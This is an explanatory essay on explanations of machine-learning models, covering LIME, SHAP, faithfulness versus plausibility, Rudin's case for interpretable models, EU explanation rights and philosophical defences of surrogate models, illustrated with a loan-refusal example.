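# Explanations of machine-learning models: persuasion, faithfulness and the comparison with simulation models in social science

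## What people ask for when they ask a model to explain itself

An explanation of a machine-learning model is an account of how the model produces its outputs, or why it produced a particular one. It can be a list of scores, a chart, a highlighted image or a few sentences of text. Researchers call the study of these accounts interpretability or explainable AI, and they disagree about their value. Readers can find an explanation convincing even if it doesn't match what the model computes, and an explanation that does match can still mislead them about the world. Social scientists had a similar argument earlier about computer simulations of societies, which critics said could persuade people by looking plausible while their assumptions remained hidden.

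Suppose a bank has records of past borrowers' incomes, debts and missed payments, and of whether they repaid. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a mathematical function (its parameters) until the outputs come close to what those borrowers did. The result is a fitted model, which the bank can use to make predictions about new cases. The phenomenon is the part of the world the data came from, here borrowers and whether they repay. When a new applicant, Anna, asks for a loan, the model gives a 40 per cent probability that she will repay. The bank lends only above 70 per cent, so it turns her down.

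If the model is a points table with six rows, Anna and the loan officer can add up her points and see where she fell short. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that its form is restricted so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. If it is a neural network with millions of parameters, it is opaque, and even engineers with full access to it can't follow how it reaches its output. So when Anna asks why, the bank runs separate software on the finished model, and the software reports that her missed payments counted most against her. This is a post-hoc explanation, an account of a fitted model that a separate method, or the model itself, produces after training.

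### Who asks, and for what

Anna may want the explanation so that she can make a stronger application next time, or because she suspects that the decision rests on a mistake and wants to contest it. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) includes both reasons. They call for different answers, because to improve her application she needs to know which changes would change the result, whereas to contest the decision she needs to know which data the bank used and whether they were correct.

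Developers also use explanations to find faults that an accuracy test misses. Lipton retells a case from Caruana and colleagues, whose model predicted a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The model predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma, presumably because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. The pattern holds in past records, so using it improves the model's accuracy on a test drawn from those records. But if a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, it might give asthmatics less care, and the pattern would no longer hold. Someone has to examine how the model uses the asthma entry to see this danger.

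Regulators and courts worry about discrimination. Overall accuracy gives them little assurance, because a model can predict reoffending well on average and still treat one racial group worse than another. Scientists often care much more about the phenomenon than the model. They hope the associations a model has learned will suggest causes, as the association between smoking and lung cancer once did, though an unobserved third factor may explain any such association.

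The interests of these people can conflict. Credit scorers have published advice on how to improve one's rating, and Lipton points out that some of it works without making borrowers any safer. For example, a customer who asks for a higher credit limit and spends as before improves her debt ratio. An explanation that helps Anna get her loan may therefore make the bank's predictions worse.

Lipton's main complaint is that people who demand interpretability rarely say what they want from it. Researchers normally score a model using only its predictions and the correct answers. Lipton argues that anyone who also asks for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. The literature he surveyed suggested trust, clues about causes, robustness in new settings, useful information for a human decision-maker, and fairness, without settling on any of them.

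Many authors say that interpretability produces trust, but "trust" can mean several things. If it means confidence that the model performs well, a record of accurate predictions already supplies it and an explanation adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease with the model, an explanation may help, though that feeling may serve no purpose. If it means willingness to hand over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong. Someone may reasonably hand over control to a model that fails only where people also fail, but a model that fails on cases people find easy needs supervision, even if its average accuracy is high.

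The word "interpretable" is also used inconsistently for models. People commonly call linear models interpretable and neural networks opaque, but a linear model with thousands of inputs is too big for anyone to hold in mind. Its individual weights can also be misleading. In Lipton's example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. He adds that humans are not transparent in any of these senses either. A loan officer's reasons are also post-hoc explanations, and the process that produces them may differ from the one that produced the decision.

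Asking for an explanation is still meaningful, but a claim to have explained a model is unclear until someone states what the explanation is for, since an explanation that serves the developer may not serve Anna.

### What European law requires

Legislators and judges in the European Union have had to decide what explanation people in Anna's position should get. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, entitles a person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision that significantly affects them is based solely on automated processing. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

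A mobile operator in Austria refused a woman, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her showed very good credit standing. The Viennese court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information contradicted the profiling behind the refusal.

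The Court of Justice held that a person can require a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A company that claims trade secrecy must hand the material to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case.

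CK is therefore entitled to an explanation that describes the calculation correctly and is short enough for her to use. It is less clear how she could tell whether it is correct. An expert appointed by the Viennese court thought she should get the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check that the agency had applied the same rule. The Court of Justice did not require the list.

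The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, adds a second right. *Article 86*, in the AI Act Service Desk's text, entitles people to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on a system's output, so the right still applies when a person gives the final approval. The right is limited to certain systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and applies only where no other EU law already provides it. Leaseurope, the leasing industry's federation, notes that the high-risk class includes systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness.

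It is doubtful whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act that July, neither changed the article nor deferred it by name. But the regulation did postpone the rules that determine which systems count as high-risk, and for credit scoring they now start on 2 December 2027. A timeline from European Parliament Research, *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the same date. Material from the Council of the EU, written while the postponement was still a proposal, states that no system counts as high-risk until those rules apply. On that reading, Article 86 is already law but has nothing to apply to for another year. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc argues that the article's practical effect may be limited in any case, because the GDPR contains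 an equivalent right.

### The model, the world and the reader

Suppose the bank's letter to Anna gives her missed payments as the main reason for the refusal. As a statement about the model's computation, this is true if the model's output depends on that entry in the way the letter describes, and the bank can check it by changing the entry and running the model again. Anna may well read it as a statement about the phenomenon, that people who miss payments are less likely to repay, perhaps because missing payments gets them into deeper trouble. Testing that claim requires evidence about borrowers, which rerunning the model cannot provide. The two kinds of statement can differ greatly. In the pneumonia case, "asthma lowers the risk" described the model correctly but was very bad advice about asthma.

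The bank may also want Anna to accept the decision and stop ringing up, an aim that concerns neither the model nor borrowers. Acceptance is a respectable goal in some settings. For example, a doctor who refuses to use an accurate diagnostic tool gets no benefit from it. But a letter can persuade Anna to accept the decision even if nothing in it is true. Lipton warned that developers who tune explanations to please people might, on purpose or by accident, produce "misleading but plausible explanations". He compared this practice to admissions offices crediting an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason for the decision is race or sex.

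### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's "true reasoning process". A loan-scoring function hardly reasons, so a faithful explanation of one describes which inputs affect the output and how the function combines them. Neither term covers how well the model represents the phenomenon it is meant to predict, so an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a bad model.

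An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, or faithful without being plausible. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system with an extra component that writes a sentence justifying each decision, trained on justifications written by people. This training teaches the component to write sentences that sound like human reasons, whether or not they match how the model reached its decision. In the worst case they describe, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model made the prediction. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may base a decision about someone's liberty on a process the model never followed.

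It is tempting to test faithfulness by asking people whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg reject this, because people who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also reject a more appealing test, which is to see whether people make better decisions when they have the explanation. Their counterexample is an imaginary tool that highlights words in a text. When the model is right, the tool highlights random content words, and when the model is wrong it highlights random punctuation marks. Users soon learn to go along with the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions improve. Yet the highlights, by construction, have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. The tool is useful and wholly unfaithful. (It would also have to know when the model is wrong, which is a lot to ask of a real one. The authors need only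 a weaker point, that any correlation between good-looking explanations and correct outputs will help users.)

What "accurately reflects" means in practice is harder to pin down. Jacovi and Goldberg found no agreed formal definition, only working assumptions behind the tests that researchers used:

- Two models that make the same predictions work in the same way. Researchers who accept this can score a surrogate model, a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one, by how often its decisions agree with the original's.
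- Similar inputs that get similar outputs deserve similar explanations.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. A researcher can then delete the parts that an explanation ranks highest and see whether the prediction changes.

The paper does not claim that these assumptions are true. They could be false, because two functions can give the same output for every applicant the bank has ever had but compute it differently.

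Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, for a particular task or region of the inputs, rather than as a yes-or-no matter. An explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, so it will diverge from the model on some inputs, and a determined critic will find them. A method might describe the bank's model well for salaried applicants and badly for self-employed ones. The bank could still use it for salaried applicants, provided it knew where the method stopped being accurate.

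### How the main tools work

**Local surrogates.** The best-known tool of this kind is LIME ("local interpretable model-agnostic explanations"). To explain Anna's refusal, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs the bank's model on each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies that most resemble hers. The linear model's weights are the explanation. They show how much a missed payment lowers the prediction and how much extra income raises it in cases close to Anna's. The person running LIME has to choose how to alter the copies and how similar a copy must be to count as close. Lipton objects that nobody can say which settings are correct without a rigorously defined objective.

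**Shapley attributions.** SHAP, another widely used tool, gives each input a score for its contribution to one prediction, a kind of explanation called feature attribution. Its scores come from a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the winnings of a team among its members. Suppose the bank's model has only two inputs, with income as feature 1 and missed payments as feature 2. The score for income is

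φ₁ = ½[v(1) − v(none)] + ½[v(1,2) − v(2)]

Here φ₁ (phi) is the amount of the prediction that the method attributes to income, and v is the model's output when only the features in parentheses are known. So v(none) is the output with nothing known about Anna, in effect the average over all applicants; v(1) is the output given only her income; v(2) is the output given only her missed payments; and v(1,2) is the actual prediction, which uses both. The first square bracket measures how much the output changes when income is added first, and the second measures how much it changes when income is added after the missed payments. Each gets a weight of one half because there are two possible orders.

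Suppose v(none) is 0.80, v(1) is 0.70, v(2) is 0.60 and v(1,2) is Anna's 0.40. Income's score is then ½(−0.10) + ½(−0.20) = −0.15, and the score for missed payments is ½(−0.20) + ½(−0.30) = −0.25. The two scores add up to −0.40, which is the difference between Anna's 0.40 and the average applicant's 0.80. With more inputs, the method averages over every order in which they could be added. Thirty inputs have more than a billion subsets, so the software usually estimates the scores or uses the model's structure to calculate them faster.

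When only the features in the brackets are known, the bank's function still requires a value in every slot, so SHAP fills the empty ones with values from other applicants and averages the results. If it draws those values without regard to what is known about Anna, it will feed the model combinations that no real person has. If it draws them only from applicants who resemble her, an input that the function does not use can still get a score because it is correlated with one that the function does use. Both versions are in use, and they can give different numbers for the same decision.

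Partial dependence plots describe a model's average behaviour, whereas LIME and SHAP start from a single case. To draw one for income, an analyst sets the income of every applicant in the file to €20,000, leaves their other entries unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. She repeats this at €30,000, €40,000 and so on, and plots the averages as a curve. A flat curve can mean that income makes no difference, or that it raises predictions for half the applicants and lowers them for the other half.

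**Saliency maps.** For a model that classifies images, a saliency map shows which pixels the output is most sensitive to. The software computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the score for the chosen class changes as each pixel changes slightly, and colours the image accordingly. The map holds only for that exact image. Lipton notes that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

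**Probes and sparse autoencoders.** Both methods examine a neural network's activations, the numbers that its intermediate layers compute. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from one layer's activations, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. If the probe succeeds, that layer contains information about tense, though the network may not use it. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require researchers to choose a property in advance. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of patterns and rebuilds each set of activations by adding up a few of them. Researchers then interpret each pattern by looking at the inputs on which it is strongly active, and give it a label such as "legal language" or "place names".

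Users can also ask a language model why it gave an answer, and the model generates a reason. Many current models generate a reasoning trace, which is text that comes before the answer. Because a language model generates each word from the text before it, the trace can affect the answer, but a reason requested afterwards cannot. The model generates both word by word, as it does all its text, and no step in that process checks them against the computation that produced the answer.

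## The case for replacing opaque models instead of explaining them

The tools described so far leave the opaque model in use and add an explanation of it. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argued that courts, hospitals and lenders should instead use models that people can understand. Rudin is a computer scientist at Duke University, and most of the algorithms she recommends come from her own group.

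### Why a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin uses "explanation" to mean a surrogate model. Suppose the bank builds one for its neural network. If the surrogate gave the same output as the network for every possible applicant, the bank could use it instead of the network. So if the bank still needs the network, the surrogate must differ from it for some applicants. Say the two agree on 90 per cent of applicants. The other 10 per cent get a wrong explanation, and Anna can't tell whether she is one of them. Rudin concludes that Anna has no good reason to trust the explanation or the network.

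A surrogate can also match a model's outputs and still misdescribe its computation. US courts use a proprietary score called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, with race among its inputs, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin thinks the accusation may have been mistaken. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a surrogate that uses race can approximate a model that never receives it.

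Rudin's argument has less force against narrower statements, such as "With €1,000 less debt you would have qualified." This can be exactly true of the bank's network, and the bank can check it by running the network once more. Rudin objects that the smallest useful change differs from person to person and may depend on circumstances that are not in the bank's data.

She also has practical objections to COMPAS, which needs more than 130 entries per defendant. If each entry has an independent 1 per cent chance of being mistyped, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error, and nobody can easily see how the error changed the score. The score also ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to account for that themselves, and some may not know it is missing.

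The model that Rudin would use instead can be very small. Her group's CORELS algorithm searches for the list of if-then rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ (lambda) is the price of a rule. At λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to remove at least one percentage point of error to earn its place. For records from Broward County, Florida, the search produced three rules. They predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. Everyone else gets a prediction of no arrest. On the same data the rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS.

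### Reasons produced after the decision

A Canadian bill of 2022 would have entitled people to "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, doubt that post-hoc methods can supply these. They distinguish three functions. In Anna's case, g would be the true relationship between borrowers' records and repayment, f the bank's opaque model of g, and h the simple function that software such as LIME fits to f. The bank refused Anna because of f. h played no part in the refusal because it didn't exist until afterwards, and Babic and Cohen call such explanations "insincere-by-design".

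LIME can also produce a different h depending on the settings its user chooses, so two honest engineers could send Anna different reasons for the same refusal. She can't plan her next application around reasons that vary like this, and a court can't use them to decide whether anyone deserves blame.

Babic and Cohen also favour interpretable models, but they expect them to be less accurate in some cases, including some in medicine. They would rather legislators faced that loss openly than accepted the "fool's gold" of post-hoc explanation. Rudin had proposed a rule designed to avoid the loss. It would ban opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions only where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling imposes neither requirement and leaves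 companies free to choose a procedure that is hard to describe.

The statistician Keith O'Rourke made the complaint about sincerity more bluntly in a post that Jessica Hullman quotes in *Not being able to say why you see a 2*. He wrote that such explanations end up as "stories" for getting predictions that agree with the model's. The agreement is imperfect, so the stories can badly mislead. Hullman, a computer scientist, mostly agreed, and recognised the problem from working with people. She had recently asked a collaborator to stop offering explanations of unexpected results in place of details of the method. The collaborator gave these explanations with so much conviction that she didn't question them until later, after time had been wasted.

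O'Rourke also answered Lipton's remark that humans aren't transparent either. People can't say how they recognise a handwritten 2, but a model is an abstraction that somebody built, and an abstraction can be simple enough to understand even when the world isn't. Hullman was less sure, because each node of a neural network is a simple abstraction too, and she doubted that understanding a node helps much in understanding the network.

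### Many models, equal accuracy

The case for replacing opaque models would be weak if interpretable models predicted badly. Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Her main reason comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who observed in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one murder. The Rashomon set is the set of models whose error is within a small margin of the best model's. Rudin argues that if this set is large and varied, it probably includes a model that people can understand.

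*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) gives conditions under which this can be proved, and *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) sketches the proof. The proof assumes that every complex model has a simple one within a distance δ (delta), where distance is how much two models differ as functions. Any ball of radius δ inside the Rashomon set therefore contains a simple model. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the set contains at least four simple models that are nearly as accurate as the best complex one.

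The proof requires a large set of models that are close to the best, and noise in the outcomes tends to produce one. Two borrowers with identical files may behave differently, so no model can predict repayment perfectly. A very flexible model will partly learn chance patterns in the training sample and do worse on new applicants. When the analyst notices this, she restricts the model's form, and a larger share of the models in the smaller family is close to the best.

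Noise also explains why replacing a model can be easier than explaining it. The bank's network always gives the same output for the same file, so a simple surrogate is wrong wherever it differs from the network. A simple model of the borrowers only has to capture the predictable part of their behaviour, which may be much less complicated. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect that simplifying a fixed model will reduce accuracy, but that fitting a simple model to noisy data often will not.

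Their main illustration is close to Anna's case. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan default and then explain it. On FICO's data, an eight-layer neural network was 72.2 per cent accurate and boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) were 72.3 per cent accurate. Logistic regression reached 73.1 per cent, and an interpretable model that adds up a few sub-scores reached 73.8. These differences are too small to rank the methods, since each figure varied by about two points between test samples. A single decision tree with seven endpoints was also about 72 per cent accurate. The organisers hadn't expected an accurate interpretable model to exist, and gave one of their prizes to the entry from Rudin's group.

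The models in this comparison relied on different inputs. When the researchers scrambled an outside agency's risk estimate, the boosted trees' error measure rose by 18 per cent and the additive model's by 1 per cent. Two banks with equally accurate models could therefore give Anna different reasons for refusing her, and each bank's reasons would be true of its own model.

### Where the claim holds in 2025 and 2026

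Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim to tables of data with noisy outcomes, such as loan defaults, reoffending and many medical risks. Breiman believed that accuracy usually requires complexity, but Rudin thinks the simple models he considered were too crude. A linear model must change a defendant's predicted risk by the same amount for every year of age. An additive model, which Rudin also counts as simple, gives each input its own curve, so the risk can fall through a person's twenties and then level off.

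People outside her group have reported similar results. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman at the time that his scorecard had slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman considered this an exception. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. That supports trying simple models first, but falls well short of showing that they predict as well as complex ones.

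The simplest interpretable models can perform much worse than opaque ones. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven tabular datasets, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives each class equal weight. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.224 and boosted trees 0.638. The paper's own network, which uses a sparse autoencoder for interpretability, scored 0.634 on that dataset. It trailed the boosted trees on six of the seven datasets, by 0.064 at most. The network therefore nearly closes the gap, but it is much harder to understand than three rules about age and prior offences.

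It is also hard to know in advance which interpretable method to use. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen of them on 216 datasets, though only against one another. The same few methods tended to perform best at predicting a quantity. But for sorting cases into two classes, as a bank does with applicants, the ranking changed from dataset to dataset, and no measurable property of the data reliably predicted it. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train.

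In October 2026 opaque models still had a small lead on tabular benchmarks. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) presents a method that came within 1.1 percentage points of TabICLv2, a large pretrained network for tabular data. For a bank deciding 100,000 applications a year, an accuracy gap of that size would mean about 1,100 more mistakes. The method fits one linear model to the whole dataset, then fits a linear correction to past cases that resemble the new one. The combined weights produce the prediction, so Anna could see exactly how much her missed payments counted. But the large network selects which past borrowers resemble her, and as Eisenberg and colleagues acknowledge, the weights don't explain that selection.

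### Medicine, images and language

Lipton's objection about the size of linear models doesn't apply to a tree with only seven endpoints. His warning about misleading weights still applies to small linear models, so a loan officer may know every number in one and still be wrong about what makes people repay. Babic and Cohen concede that they can't define the boundary of interpretability either, and treat interpretability as a spectrum that depends partly on the reader. Experiments have to test whether small models help their readers in practice.

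The difficulty with replacing opaque models in medicine is accuracy. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, notes that the systems that matched specialists at reading medical images all used deep learning, meaning neural networks with many layers. He thinks regression models and decision trees are unlikely to replace them. He defends a hybrid, a deep network with interpretable parts built in. His example is a system for reading mammograms, developed by a team that included Rudin. It compares regions of a new scan with typical regions from earlier cases and uses the resemblance to estimate whether a lesion is malignant. On a measure of how well a reader separates malignant from benign lesions, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, radiologists scored 0.91 and the system about 0.84. Grote could not find out how a deep network without the interpretable parts would have done on the same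 scans, so it is unknown how much accuracy, if any, was lost by including them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a review by Rudin and her collaborators, is more confident and reports that image networks of this type perform as well as their unconstrained versions. Even if they do, the network has learned for itself what counts as a resemblance, so a radiologist can see that it matched one patch to another without knowing whether the match rests on the edge of the lesion or the brightness of the film. Grote asks whether building such a component into the last layers, rather than adding it on top, makes any difference to faithfulness. If it doesn't, the line between an interpretable model and a post-hoc explanation is less clear than Rudin's argument requires.

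Rudin's criticism of surrogates still applies to language models, but her remedy doesn't, because there is no comparable interpretable model to switch to. Rudin and colleagues make an exception for cases in which nobody has a practical way to build an interpretable model. Rudin accepts that enormously complex networks dominate both vision and language, and her theory gives a reason. A photograph of a chair always shows a chair, so the labels contain little noise, and without noise there may be few good models, none of them simple.

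### Testing behaviour instead

Some researchers think that neither explanation nor interpretability is needed for trust. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, points out that doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and that patients learn to trust a pacemaker as it keeps working. On this view, trusting a model means expecting it to meet what Shen calls a contract, which has to specify the task, the kind of data and what would count as success. People estimate the probability that the model will meet the contract from evidence about its behaviour, so they need to be able to run it whenever they like, on inputs of their choice. They don't need to see inside it, and a weak transparent model may deserve less trust than a strong opaque one.

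The philosopher Alex John London makes a similar case about medicine, and Grote summarises and answers it. Doctors prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody understands because trials have shown that they work, and London would hold diagnostic models to the same standard. Grote replies that a model's results don't carry over to new settings as well as a drug's. One system for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but when a hospital in Thailand used it, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade. Several models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy turned out to be using text markers and the position of the patient's shoulders. Good average performance also doesn't guarantee a correct result for an individual patient, and a doctor who knows only the average has little basis for overruling the model.

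Shen could answer that these failures call for more testing under the conditions in which people will use the model. Such testing would help, but somebody has to think of the right test. To catch the pneumonia model's error about asthma by testing alone, a hospital would have needed records of asthmatics who had not received aggressive treatment, and a reason to look at them separately. Anyone who could read the model would have seen the entry for asthma and asked about it. Shen allows for this, noting that interpretability helps when people haven't fully specified what they are trusting the model to do.

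## The case for explanations as simplified models of a model

Rudin argued that any surrogate simpler than the bank's network must give some applicants a wrong explanation. Defenders of post-hoc explanation accept this, but don't think it rules out using surrogates to explain the network. Scientists often explain things with models they know to be false, and this is accepted practice. A surrogate is also a simplified model, although its target is another model instead of a gas or a planet. On this view, the bank should ask whether the surrogate's errors matter for the purpose at hand.

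### How a false law can explain

The usual example is the ideal gas law:

PV = nRT

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V, amount n and temperature T of a gas, where R is a constant. The law explains why a balloon swells as it rises: the pressure falls, so the volume grows. Physicists derive it by assuming that the particles of a gas never interact, but real particles attract and repel one another. This false assumption is an idealisation, a deliberate distortion that helps people understand the model's target.

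Physicists also have a more accurate equation, which corrects for the interactions:

PV / nRT = 1 + B/v + C/v² + …

Here v is the volume per unit of gas (V divided by n), and B and C are numbers that depend on the gas and its temperature. In a thin gas v is large, so the corrections almost vanish. For carbon dioxide at room temperature, the first correction is about half a per cent at normal atmospheric pressure and about 5 per cent at ten times that pressure. A physicist can therefore work out how wrong the ideal law will be before relying on it.

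The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, argues that the ideal gas law can be the better explanation even for someone who has the accurate equation. Setting the interactions between molecules to zero makes it obvious that these interactions hardly affect the pressure of a thin gas, which is harder to see in the longer equation.

Her example of a bad idealisation is a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spreads only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. As a result, the model overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption had to be dropped. Like the gas law, the nitrogen model contains a known falsehood. But people wanted the nitrogen model to show where pollution came from, and the distance it travels from roads makes a large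 difference to that.

*Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (2026) offers a more permissive defence, based on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's idea that a theory need not be literally true as long as it fits what people observe and is useful to them. Such a theory may be enough for predicting what an opaque model will do, but it is not enough for a defendant who wants to know whether COMPAS uses race, because a surrogate can fit all the past scores and still be wrong about that.

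### Approximations with a limited range

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, compare tools such as LIME to Newtonian physics. Newton's laws are accurate enough for most everyday engineering, but GPS satellites would give poor positions if their designers ignored general relativity. Engineers can use Newton's laws safely because they know these limits. Mittelstadt and colleagues think a surrogate model's limits must be documented too, so that readers know where it is accurate, where it breaks down, and where its behaviour is uncertain. Otherwise readers may mistake a description of a few similar cases for a description of the whole model.

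Mittelstadt and colleagues use the example of identifying a bee to show why it is hard to say how far a linear surrogate can be trusted. Suppose you believe a creature is a bee because it has six legs and four wings. If you learn that it has three wings, you will probably assume it lost one. If it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear model gives legs one fixed weight and wings another, so it can't represent the jump between three wings and two, or the way the spider classification depends on the combination of legs and wings.

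The choice of substitute values can change explanations for images, just as it can change SHAP's scores. If the software replaces parts of a photograph with grey, pixels that were already grey will seem to have no effect. If it blurs the photograph instead, fine texture will seem to matter and colour will not. Someone who sees only the finished explanation can't tell which substitute the software used.

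Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that these approximations can be very useful to developers and trained professionals, who can put many "what if" questions to them. They doubt that people in Anna's position get much from them. For her they prefer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to her application that would have changed the result. They had proposed a way to find one themselves. The software looks for an altered application c that minimises

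λ(f(c) − t)² + d(c, x)

where f is the bank's model, x is Anna's real application, t is the output she needs (here 0.70), and d measures how much c differs from x. The weight λ rises until f(c) is close enough to t. The bank can check the result exactly, so there is no approximation whose range Anna needs to know. But she learns about only one altered application, and it may involve a change that she can't make or doesn't care about.

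### Sullivan's test for deceptive explanations

Mittelstadt and colleagues want readers to know a surrogate's limits, and Sullivan asks when a surrogate with known limits is still good enough. Researchers had shown that explanation methods disagree with the models they describe and with each other, but they had rarely asked whether these disagreements did any harm. Sullivan's framework, "separating idealization from deceptive 'explanations'", has four stages.

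The case for treating explanations as simplified models starts with what an explanation is for. Anna might want to understand the refusal, contest it or reverse it, and each aim requires the explanation to be accurate about different things. LIME's designers said they wanted to establish trust, an aim that Sullivan, like Lipton, finds too vague.

Next, the researchers have to say what kind of simplification they are making and why it suits the purpose. Sullivan assumes for the sake of argument that LIME and SHAP are attempts at minimalist idealisation, an idea she takes from Michael Strevens. A minimalist model keeps the factors that made a difference to the outcome and distorts only those that didn't. The ideal gas law is a minimalist model at low pressure, because the interactions between molecules that it ignores make almost no difference there.

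In the third stage, Sullivan considers several ways to test whether an explanation meets that standard. In the strictest, which she calls *map*, the explanation must give the same output as the opaque model for every input. In *elimination*, a tester removes from Anna's application any or all of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant to her case, and checks that the bank's model still makes the same decision. Either test can be relaxed to require only some minimum probability of passing. A developer looking for faults might accept that, but Anna wants the actual reason for her refusal, not the most probable one.

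The last stage concerns the person who receives the explanation. Even a good idealisation fails if its reader takes it for the literal truth, or if a company picks whichever version its customers will like most. Sullivan wants user studies to check that readers understand an explanation's purpose and limits.

Sullivan finds that LIME and SHAP fail at the third stage. In one comparison that she cites, even the best method only approached 85 per cent agreement with the opaque model, and LIME often did worse. However, *map* is an unreasonable test for a surrogate because, by Rudin's argument, a surrogate that passed it could replace the bank's network. *Elimination* suits Anna's case better, but Sullivan knew of no experiment that had carried it out. Her indirect evidence is that small changes to an input can greatly change the explanation, and that researchers had hidden a model's most important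 feature from both LIME and SHAP. These results show that the methods can fail badly, but not how often they fail on a model that nobody has rigged.

Sullivan's objection to counterfactual explanations is more persuasive. "With €1,000 less debt you would have qualified" may be exactly true of the bank's network, but somebody chose that change from many possible ones. If the aim is to help Anna get a loan, the software will leave out anything she can't change, such as her age, even though it might have counted most against her. Sullivan has no objection to such a letter if the bank presents it as advice, but it is deceptive if the bank presents it as the reason for the refusal.

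The advice may also be bad. If Anna takes the €1,000 from her savings, her savings entry falls, and the network may refuse her again. To avoid this, the software would need a model of how changes in one part of a borrower's finances affect the rest, which means knowing something about borrowers as well as the network. According to a survey that Sullivan cites, most research on this kind of advice doesn't attempt such a model.

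Sullivan suggests using several explanation methods together, as chemists use two incompatible models of the chemical bond because each is good for different things. An attack designed to fool LIME didn't work on SHAP, so a second method can catch some manipulation. But nobody has a rule for combining explanations that conflict, and seeing several at once can confuse people. She thinks the approach may be useful only to engineers who audit models.

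### Toy models of another model

Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, defends surrogates that summarise a whole model in a form non-experts can follow, such as a short decision tree. He compares them to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and are not meant to resemble closely what they represent. Examples include Boyle's law, which relates the pressure of a gas to its volume, and Thomas Schelling's model of segregation.

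One of his examples concerns type 2 diabetes. Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to classify patients as high or low risk from their prescriptions, demographic details and diagnosis codes. They then extracted a single small tree from it, which was less accurate than the forest but which people could use. In a user study, participants correctly answered more questions about high-risk groups with the tree than with a list of rules.

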